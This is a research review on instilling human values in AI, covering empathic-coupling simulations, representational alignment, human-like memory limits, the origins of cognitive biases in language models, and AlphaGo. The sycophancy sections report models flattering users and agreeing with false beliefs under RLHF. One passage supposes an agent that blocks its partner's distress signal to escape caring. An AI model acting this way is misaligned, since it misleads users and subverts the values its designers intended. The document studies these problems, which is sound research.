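Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the distinction in a much simpler agent. It learns nothing and follows fixed equations, so anyone can trace why it acts. Its distress is its own energy shortfall plus λ times its partner's, where λ is the coupling strength. It picks the actions that it predicts will lead to the best state for itself.

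In the simplest test, the possessor has one piece of food. On a scale from 0 to 1, its energy is 0.55 and its partner's is 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the possessor switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. At λ = 0.95, the possessor finishes with 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19, so the partner gains exactly the 0.25 that the possessor loses.

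The second test takes place in a corridor, where the possessor has to fetch food from one end and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other. The coupled agent handed over the food at the ninth of 18 steps. It finished with 0.14 less energy than an uncoupled agent, while its partner finished with 0.25 more. When Sanyal switched the coupling off, or supplied the wrong energy level for the partner, the helping stopped.

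The figure of 0.91 applies only to that one choice. In the corridor, a coupling of 0.25 was enough to save the partner as long as living and moving used little energy. When Sanyal made both use more energy and changed how much energy food provided, no coupling up to 1 was enough in either the medium or the harshest setting, so caring more about the partner didn't make up for the agent's lack of ability. The agent looked only ten steps ahead, and one that planned further or moved faster might have succeeded.

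### Whether vulnerability does any of the work

Some researchers propose making robots vulnerable so that they can empathise. Kingson Man and the neurologist Antonio Damasio wrote in 2019 about designing feeling machines around homeostasis. In 2023 they, Leonardo Christov-Moore and others presented artificial empathy as a way to keep robots from becoming antisocial. If a machine can care about others only if it can itself be harmed, then vulnerability is a value-supporting limit.

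The simulations don't establish this. Every agent had needs, yet some let their partners starve, so needs alone are not enough. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier report of the work, drew the same conclusion and called for some motive beyond each agent's own balance. No version tested coupling without needs, so the experiments can't show that needs are necessary either.

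The arithmetic of the first world suggests that they aren't. Without the possessor's own drive in the formula, passing food to a hungry partner still earns 1.47 and eating earns nothing. An agent that never got hungry would pass food whenever its partner was hungry. It would also have more time to help, because it would never have to stop to eat.

Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable only if looking after itself gets harder as its condition worsens, so an agent can have needs without being vulnerable. Low energy impaired an agent while the run continued only in the open field, but coupled agents also learned to help in the other two worlds.

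In these simulations, the coupling is a term in the reward, and a designer could include it with or without vulnerability. Sanyal denies that coupling is just a relabelled reward for helping, because the partner's state enters through the agent's own distress and the agent rates only its own predicted state. But the difference seems small, because that rating includes the coupled distress with a weight of −0.4, so the partner's shortfall lowers it directly. A designer who wrote in a penalty for the partner's hunger could produce much the same behaviour, and switching off that penalty would also stop the helping. Sanyal also acknowledges that without coupling, the partner's energy cannot affect the agent's choices. The test's design therefore guaranteed that merely observing the partner would not lead the agent to help.

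Vulnerability might still help an agent learn what distress is. In the experiment with expressions, the possessor could interpret its partner's hunger because it had been hungry itself. But it might need that experience only during training, and engineers could then remove the hunger and keep the understanding.

### Human judgements of similarity

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether representational alignment with people helps an agent learn what people consider moral. They used short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and another 200 judged how similar the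 actions were.

The agent received a fixed table of similarities. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions, drawn from only 25 of the 50, and received roughly the average human rating as its reward. It then stopped learning and chose among the other 25, so it had to guess their ratings from what it already knew.

The theoretical part of the work uses this formula for the guesses:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

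Here *y* contains the known ratings, *K* the similarities among the known actions, and *K*<sub>*</sub> the similarities between known and new ones. With one known action and one new action, the formula reduces to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c}{\sigma^2}\,y$$

where *c* is the similarity between the two actions and *σ²* is the known action's similarity to itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stealing the quarter has a rating of 10, which is 40 points below the midpoint, and that *σ²* is 1. If people give stealing and refusing to pay the taxi driver a similarity of 0.8, the guess for the taxi is 0.8 × −40, or 32 points below the midpoint, which is a rating of 18. An agent whose table gives the pair a similarity of 0.1 would guess 46. It would think cheating the driver was almost neutral, although it had learned the correct rating for stealing.

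Wynn and colleagues first ran more than 2,300 simulations with invented ratings and deliberately corrupted tables. The more a table differed from the correct one, the worse the agent chose. Beyond a certain point, it did worse than an agent that ignored similarities. The researchers then used tables from 20 language models. Correlations with people's judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest.

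For the 25 new actions, agents with more human-like tables chose actions with higher moral ratings (correlation 0.63) and made fewer harmful choices (those rated below 50; correlation −0.69). As the theory predicts, the similarities between known and new actions mattered more than the similarities among known actions.

The results during learning were less clear-cut. Better-aligned agents earned higher average ratings (0.36) but also made slightly more choices rated below 50 (0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions just under the cutoff and far fewer very bad ones. They learned more safely in that they avoided the worst actions, but they didn't break fewer rules.

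### When human concepts are the wrong ones

Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that "non-human representations may be better for some tasks". To test this, they rewarded agents for choosing actions with long descriptions, and built a table in which descriptions counted as similar if they had about the same number of characters. In that table, stealing a quarter is closer to wearing a scary costume than to cheating a taxi driver.

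| Reward | Similarities | Average reward while learning | Choices below 50 while learning | Average reward on new actions | Choices below 50 on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rating | Human | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Moral rating | Length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

The human table was much better for morality and somewhat worse for learning about length. Neither table worked well for the length of new descriptions, and those results depended heavily on which 25 actions the agent had learned from.

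If a system could use only one set of concepts, human ones might therefore hold it back at tasks that people think about badly. A frozen table imposes that limit, but a larger system might use human concepts to judge harm and different ones to design a molecule. The experiment doesn't test this, and it might be hard to keep the two sets connected, because the system would have to recognise that something it described in its own terms was also what people call poisoning.

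Human-like concepts also made it easier to learn qualities that are not moral values. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, including honesty, popularity and social status. On new actions, alignment correlated at least as strongly with success at finding those that raise a person's status (0.55) as with success at finding honest ones (0.41). Giving an AI human concepts makes it easier to teach both honesty and status-seeking, and what the AI learns still depends on what the engineer rewards.

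The benefit was much smaller in more capable systems. When Wynn and colleagues gave nine language models the moral task in words, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run. Alignment correlated only weakly with the models' average reward (0.10) and immoral choices (−0.16). Wynn and colleagues think the models' extensive training on human preferences had left little room for improvement. The results from the simple agents show that similarity judgements can matter to a learner that starts with nothing else, but a modern language model already has much more to draw on.

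### The idea that less is more

The best-known argument that a human limitation helps people learn concerns language rather than values. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that young children's limited memory helps them learn language, an idea she called "less is more". Young children can take in only short stretches of speech, so they first learn words and simple patterns, then build on these as their memory grows.

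Limited memory may also explain why children make inconsistent speech more regular. When people around them switch unpredictably between two forms of a word, children are more likely than adult learners to settle on one. According to *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2017), learners with limited memory may do this because they have trouble storing and recalling the rarer form, although the evidence points more to recall than to storage.

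Jeffrey Elman reported a similar effect in a small neural network in 1993. The network learned an artificial grammar better if its memory started short and gradually lengthened, or if it saw simple sentences before complicated ones. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) separates two hypotheses in this work. One is that learners benefit from material that gets harder, and the other is that a limited memory forces them to break language into manageable chunks. An engineer could use gradually harder material or a limited memory without using both.

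*Less is More* extends the argument to intelligence in general and suggests that the brain's limits push it towards compact, abstract ideas. If so, an AI without those limits might miss some of what makes human learning efficient. But modern language models learned grammar very well with exact access to thousands of earlier words, so the limits can't be necessary when text is plentiful.

### Language models that forget

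In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained small language models on 10 or 100 million words and made the influence of earlier words fade with distance. At first this made the models slightly worse, and some of their spelling broke down, because they process words in pieces and were losing the start of a word before they reached its end. People briefly retain the last moment of speech almost perfectly. When Thamma and Heilbron added a similar buffer of about three to seven words, the models did better than those with perfect memory.

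They also tested whether forgetting made the models more like people. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers can compare the probability a model gives each word with how long people spend reading it. The models with forgetting predicted reading times less well, even though they had become better at grammar.

In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory limit in models trained on up to two billion word pieces. Under one kind, a model's access to an earlier word depends on which words come in between. They trained some models with this limit fixed and others with a limit they gradually relaxed.

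| Limit on memory | Size of training text | Effect on language learning | Match with human reading times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades at once | 10 million words | Slightly worse | – |
| Keeps a few words, then fades | 10 million words | Grammar score up 1.0 point | Worse |
| Keeps a few words, then fades | 100 million words | Grammar score up 2.3 points | Worse |
| Short window of two to five word pieces | 10 million to 2 billion | – | Worse |
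| Depends on the words in between, fixed | 10 million to 2 billion | – | No significant change |
| Depends on the words in between, gradually relaxed | 10 and 100 million | Better grammar than with any fixed limit | Worse than when fixed |

The comparisons in the first five rows are with models that had no such limit. In the last row, models whose limit relaxed during training did better than models whose limit tightened, as Newport's idea predicts. But Bu and colleagues found no gain in grammar when they relaxed a limit based only on distance, although other researchers had found one in an earlier experiment. The benefit seems to depend on details of the design.

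Even where limits helped a model learn, they didn't have to be permanent. A model can start with a short memory and finish with a complete one. If early dependence helps a person learn to care, an engineer might likewise make an AI dependent only at first. That is just an analogy, because none of these experiments taught a model to care about anything. A value might also fade once the dependence ended.

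Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink when models train on billions or trillions of words, since a model can then learn from the text that nearby words usually matter most. Their results also count against assuming that a human-like limit produces human-like behaviour, because the models with fading memory responded to text less like people than the models without it did.

### A child's share of words

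In the BabyLM Challenge, competitors train language models on no more words than a child might encounter. According to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, children need fewer than 100 million words to learn language, while large language models typically use a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Competitors have tried many ideas from childhood, including training in stages of increasing difficulty.

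Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that presenting material in such stages was again the most common approach, but that the best models came from changes to the model's design or to what it had to predict during training. One of the winners, for example, spent more of its training on the words that were hardest for it to predict, whereas teachers rarely start children on the hardest material.

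The 2025 challenge also let small models learn from a larger one. In the winning entry, the student continued a story and a teacher model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. This entry averaged 37.6 across the tests, compared with 43.5 for the best model trained on text alone. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary text. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same basic design, having a teacher made little difference. The model trained on text alone averaged 36.2, and the one that also received a teacher's corrections in words averaged 37.3.

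In 2026 the organisers folded interaction into the main competition and added a track for several languages, as BabyLM (2026) explains.

Speech addressed to children has not proved ideal training material either. A 2021 experiment found that models trained on it could outperform models trained on the same amount of adult text. But Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in English, French and German with two kinds of model, and in most cases the models trained on Wikipedia had better grammar.

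Verbs are an apparent exception, because speech to children seemed to help models learn what they mean, but this advantage may come from spoken language in general. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) removed information about sentence structure from the training text and measured how much the models' grasp of verbs declined. It declined less in models trained on speech, whether to children or between adults, than in models trained on writing.

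These models are not much like children in other respects. They learn from a fixed body of text, with no needs to express and no one to please. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports another difference, in how vocabulary grows. That staged text did not help these models is therefore weak evidence about childhood itself. It is more relevant to model raising, which would also use staged text, though mainly to instil values rather than improve grammar.

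### What small experiments leave out

Byrnes points out that people sometimes relieve their sympathy by looking away, but neither food-sharing simulation gives the helper a way to do so. If Sanyal's possessor could block its partner's signal, its equations imply that it would do best to block the signal and eat the food, because this would remove the partner's distress from its calculations and reduce its own distress. A system that could alter its own sensors would need some reason not to, such as pride in being considerate or a rule that it couldn't override.

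The food-sharing worlds are also too simple to show whether caring is compatible with superhuman ability, because an agent that can only eat, pass or move has no opportunity to outperform the best human. They can't reveal a bias such as anchoring either, because the agent never has to estimate anything from misleading information.

Language models could show such biases, and a researcher could in principle train two of them on the same facts, but include a human-like upbringing in only one model's text. Small models would make this practical, since the researcher could control every sentence in their training text. But Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on at most 100 million words can't reliably pick up a task from a prompt, and they cite evidence that this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion word pieces. An ordinary anchoring test puts a number in the prompt and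 asks for an estimate, so the models would have to train on far more text than any child encounters before anyone could test them for anchoring.

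## Where human biases in language models come from

Researchers have tested many full-sized language models for anchoring and similar errors, and found several human biases. A bias could come from the human text used in pretraining or from the examples and ratings used in later training. If it comes from the text, any model that learns from human writing may have it, whatever values developers teach it afterwards. If it comes from the examples or ratings, the method developers use to teach values is the cause.

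### Scoring a bias

Researchers measure a bias by asking a model two versions of the same question. The control version is neutral, and the treatment version adds something that shouldn't affect the answer. Any consistent difference between the answers counts as bias.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give an example for anchoring. The prompt tells the model to imagine that it manages quality assurance at a semiconductor company and has to decide how much testing equipment to use for a new protocol. The control version asks, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment version first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Both offer the same options, from 0% to 100%. In simplified form, the score is

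$$m = k \cdot \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

Here *a*₁ is the control answer, *a*₂ is the treatment answer, and *k* is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's would. In this test people would choose a higher figure after seeing the anchor, so *k* is −1. For example, if the model chose 50% in the control version and 70% in the treatment version, its score would be −1 × (50 − 70) / 70, or about 0.29. A score of zero would mean the anchor made no difference, and a negative score would mean the model's answer moved in the opposite direction from people's.

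The anchor in this example may be somewhat relevant. A manager who hears the question about 74% could reasonably guess that someone considers 74% a sensible figure. Psychologists can rule this out with human participants by spinning a wheel to pick the number.

### Two base models and two sets of instructions

Itzhak and colleagues wanted to know whether such biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. They started with two base models (models that have only been pretrained), OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo-7B's developers had also made a version fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5-11B's developers had made one fine-tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

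The researchers trained each base model on each set of instructions, a method they call cross-tuning. Because chance also affects training, for instance through the order of the examples, they ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds. They then scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases.

Models with the same base had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main source of the biases. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 by instructions and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

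A score of 0.104 is still far from 1, so the groups overlapped a great deal. Chance also affected the results. Three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2, differing only in random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Someone who tested only one of these models could easily have got the direction of the bias wrong.

The averages for four of the 32 biases show how varied the results were:

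| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically. The first three biases depended mainly on the base model, but loss aversion depended on the instructions. All six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher for loss aversion than any of the six trained on Flan. Among 32 biases, one such exception could be a coincidence, but the overall result clearly doesn't apply equally to every bias.

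### What later training adds

Fine-tuning can also change a bias a lot. In the versions released by the original developers, fine-tuning raised T5's score for belief bias from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Both base models scored near zero, so testing them before fine-tuning would have given almost no sign of either change.

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. The cross-tuned models support this, because OLMo's belief bias stayed negative and T5's stayed positive whichever instructions they were fine-tuned on. The strength of the bias was less stable than its direction. T5's belief bias score reached only 0.10 when the researchers fine-tuned it themselves, using a less resource-intensive method and a small sample of Flan.

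The experiment doesn't show that human text causes the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, and any of these differences could explain why their biases differ. A better test would be to train the same design on different collections of text, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

Training on instruction data also differs from value training. Tulu-2 was meant to make models more helpful, but both datasets consist of examples to imitate, not people's ratings of a model's answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether teaching a model values through human approval makes it more biased.

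Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base models with the finished versions that developers release. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They then counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the answer it suggested.

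| Model family | Switches by the base model | Switches by the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, nearly all of this weakness appeared after pretraining. A base model that gets fewer answers right has fewer chances to switch away from a right answer, but that probably doesn't explain differences this large. The base models also resisted misleading examples, which contain no request, so they weren't just missing what the user wanted. But the finished models had been through several kinds of later training, so the comparison can't show which kind was responsible.

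Qwen is the exception. Its developers used earlier finished models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues think this may be part of the reason, but they couldn't test it.

Later training can also weaken one bias while strengthening another. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes models trained on instructions but not on human preferences. The smaller base model strongly favoured the first option in multiple-choice questions, with an effect size of 0.79 on the easier set, and instruction training reduced this to 0.05. In the larger model, the effect fell from 0.23 to 0.01. But when a question gave too little information to answer, the larger model's bias towards stereotyped answers rose from 0.08 to 0.15.

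Stereotypes seem to begin in pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared base and finished models from three families and found that later training changed the strength of stereotyped preferences only modestly and left the parts of the network that produced them much the same. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the biases it classes as deep stayed near their pretrained level during later training, while those it classes as shallow grew at every later stage.

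### More time to reason

If a bias comes from limited computation, as Griffiths's account would suggest, more reasoning should reduce it, but a bias copied from people may remain. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests used 30 short descriptions of decisions, five for each of six biases. Each test was repeated ten times with different amounts of reasoning requested, for a total of 12,350 calls to the models.

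Kraishan divides the shift in a model's answers by the length of the answer scale. The invented answers of 50% and 70% would score 0.20 by this method instead of 0.29, so comparing the direction of his results with Itzhak and colleagues' is safer than comparing the size.

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
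| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

In all seven models, anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, while framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment went in the opposite direction. Escalation of commitment is essentially the sunk cost fallacy, which Pope expected to be a regular product of how people learn. The models learned from the writing of people who commit this fallacy, yet if anything they leaned slightly the other way.

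The number of calls makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Repeating the same five vignettes thousands of times shows precisely how the models answer those five, but little about how they would answer others. When Kraishan treated each vignette as one observation and corrected for testing six biases, only anchoring and the reversed framing effect were statistically reliable. Results varied so much across the five loss-aversion vignettes that their average means little.

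A negative score doesn't show good judgement either, because a model with a reversed framing effect still changes its answer when the wording changes. Loss aversion may be an exception. On Kraishan's questions, an agent that chose the option with the best average outcome would also lean away from the human pattern. If the models were doing this, their negative loss aversion scores wouldn't indicate a mistake.

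The reversed framing effect also conflicts with Itzhak and colleagues' results, in which OLMo scored about 0.5 in the human direction on questions from the same collection. Kraishan suggests that newer models may have overcorrected because developers trained them heavily to give answers that people consider rational. The five framing vignettes may also have been unusual. Running all the questions on old and new models with the same scoring method would help settle this, but nobody has done it yet.

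More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Reasoning models' bias scores were on average 0.031 further from zero than those of similar models without reasoning, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.074. However, Kraishan's requests for more reasoning often had little effect on how much the models reasoned. He allowed up to 8,192 tokens, or pieces of words, but Claude never averaged more than 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models used more than 1,000 even when he asked for none.

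The cleanest comparison is with Claude, where the same network showed no less bias with several hundred tokens of reasoning than with none. This slightly favours the view that language models copied anchoring from people over the view that they anchor to save effort, although a model could also reason about the wrong part of the problem. Asking the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average. With so few vignettes, the drop could be due to chance.

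Some current models are more capable than the ones Kraishan tested and may have different biases. Still, his results make it doubtful that longer reasoning alone can remove anchoring.

### Raters who prefer agreement

People's ratings can also add biases. A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found, in records of people's preferences, that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

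OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training on human ratings. It makes each answer *y* more or less likely according to its reward *r*:

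$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here *π*<sub>base</sub>(*y*) is the answer's probability before this training, *π*<sub>β</sub>(*y*) is its probability afterwards, and *β* is the strength of the training. As an invented example, suppose that before training the model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer earns one more unit of reward than every correcting answer, training raises agreement to 40% with *β* = 1 and to 65% with *β* = 2. If correcting answers earn the extra unit instead, training with *β* = 1 lowers agreement to 8%.

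Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which are programs that predict people's ratings of answers, favour agreement. For each of many questions in which a user suggested something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less on the others.

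Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might reward agreement because it seems more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. Better-informed raters would help with the false beliefs, but they might still reward agreement, because someone can know that an answer is wrong and still find it kinder. The researchers conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person asks the question and rates the answers.

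Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, think this explanation blames raters too much. Agreeing is often right, since many of the things users say are true. They examined three collections of human preferences and found that people did prefer more agreeable answers, but only slightly:

| Collection | Who chose the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, in percentage points |
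|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers. The two collections contain different questions and answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole contrast. Still, human approval probably does not always reward flattery to the same degree.

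These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, because strong training can amplify a small average preference. They also suggest that a developer could reduce unjustified agreement by checking which kinds of question training rewards it on and giving those examples less weight.

Replacing human raters with a program doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one language model write marking criteria based on values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, then used the criteria to train a small model. After 1,000 steps, the small model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

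Ibrahim and colleagues found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to teaching a model a human value and getting a human weakness along with it. Byrnes expected something similar of an AI that modelled itself on the usual idea of a helpful person. But a designer may be able to separate the value from the weakness by rewarding warmth only when the answer is also correct.

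Some sycophancy arises without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, more than twice the effect of their marking criteria.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. They haven't tested this exact correction. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which a model can express through hints and omissions. Other researchers have reduced sycophancy with a simpler penalty. Gupta and colleagues instead altered the internal activity of trained models as the models answered, which corrected 7–20% of the errors caused by misleading cues.

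### Raters who prefer familiar wording

Raters also tend to favour familiar wording. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and connect it to findings that people like things more after seeing them repeatedly and tend to think easy-to-read text is truer and better.

To test whether raters favor typical answers, the researchers took 6,874 pairs in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave to its words. Raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. This preference may not be entirely a bias, since conventional wording can be easier to follow and the researchers had matched the answers only for correctness.

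A taste for familiar wording can make a model repetitive. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is an answer's real quality plus *α* times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Among equally good answers, training then gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose a base model knows two equally good jokes about coffee and tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If *γ* is 5, the trained model tells the first joke 88% of the time. If *γ* is 10, it does so 98% of the time. The raters never needed to dislike the second joke, only to find the first a little more familiar.

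Models can still give the less familiar answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, and in creative writing this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), simply asking for many answers works about as well. So raters' taste seems to change what a model says by default more than what it can say.

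Training examples, as well as ratings, can make a model's writing repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced the loss of variety to the stage where models learn from preferences, but it also describes a model whose habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse came from 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that found a major loss of variety when models learn from examples, before any ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that learning from examples can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the examples.

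### Text, approval and biases that aren't human

Stereotypes are the clearest case of a bias that comes from human text, because base models already have them and later training mostly leaves them in place. Anchoring probably comes from human text too. People anchor, as did all seven of Kraishan's models and, on average, all four of Itzhak and colleagues' combinations. But nobody has trained a model on text by people who don't anchor, so the cause could be something else that these models share. Capuchin monkeys show an endowment effect without any exposure to text, so a bias that people and language models share need not come from human writing.

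Flattery and the preference for familiar wording depend more on human approval. *CogBias* (2026) similarly separates biases of judgement from those that come from training on human feedback. The two kinds need different remedies, since choosing better raters won't remove anchoring that a model learned from text, and cleaning up the text won't stop raters from rewarding flattery.

The reversed framing effect differs from the human one, whatever caused it. A developer who checked a model only for the usual human biases might conclude that wording had no effect on its answers. The sunk cost results also suggest that a model's biases can differ from human ones, but they are much weaker evidence.

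If anchoring comes from pretraining, teaching a model human values doesn't cause it, because a model with no training in values would have it too. Sycophancy is more closely tied to such teaching, but the connection is loose. The preference for agreement almost disappeared in one of the three collections of ratings, and for most of Shapira and colleagues' questions, correcting the user earned the higher reward.

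Model raising would make these sources harder to tell apart. The language models that rewrite the training text would already have learned from human approval, so the new model could pick up their flattery and stock phrases from the start of training. Qwen's base model may be an early example, since it was trained partly on text written by finished models.

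## Whether learning from people caps performance: games and today's models

Copying human errors is a separate problem from being limited to human ability. A language model could share people's anchoring bias and still be better than any person at mathematics. Limits on ability are easiest to study in games, because match results measure skill precisely.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind trained the first versions of AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, to imitate the moves in 100,000 top amateur games, then had the program play against itself and learn from the results (Quanta Magazine, 2017). In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Imitating amateurs hadn't limited it to amateur level, because it could then improve through self-play.

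AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, skipped the first stage. According to Scientific American, Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind wrote that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with the rules and random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search that looked ahead from those suggestions usually found better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

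That score exaggerates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes in the network's design were each worth around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning method and the same kind of network, but also human games and some input features that people had designed. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, but lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185.

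Silver and colleagues warn that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to copy it. If human games imposed a ceiling on AlphaGo Master, it was far above the level of the best human player. A network that learned only to predict experts' moves played much worse than AlphaGo Master. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

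AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Some human habits in Go are evidently just good moves that a learner can find without copying anyone.

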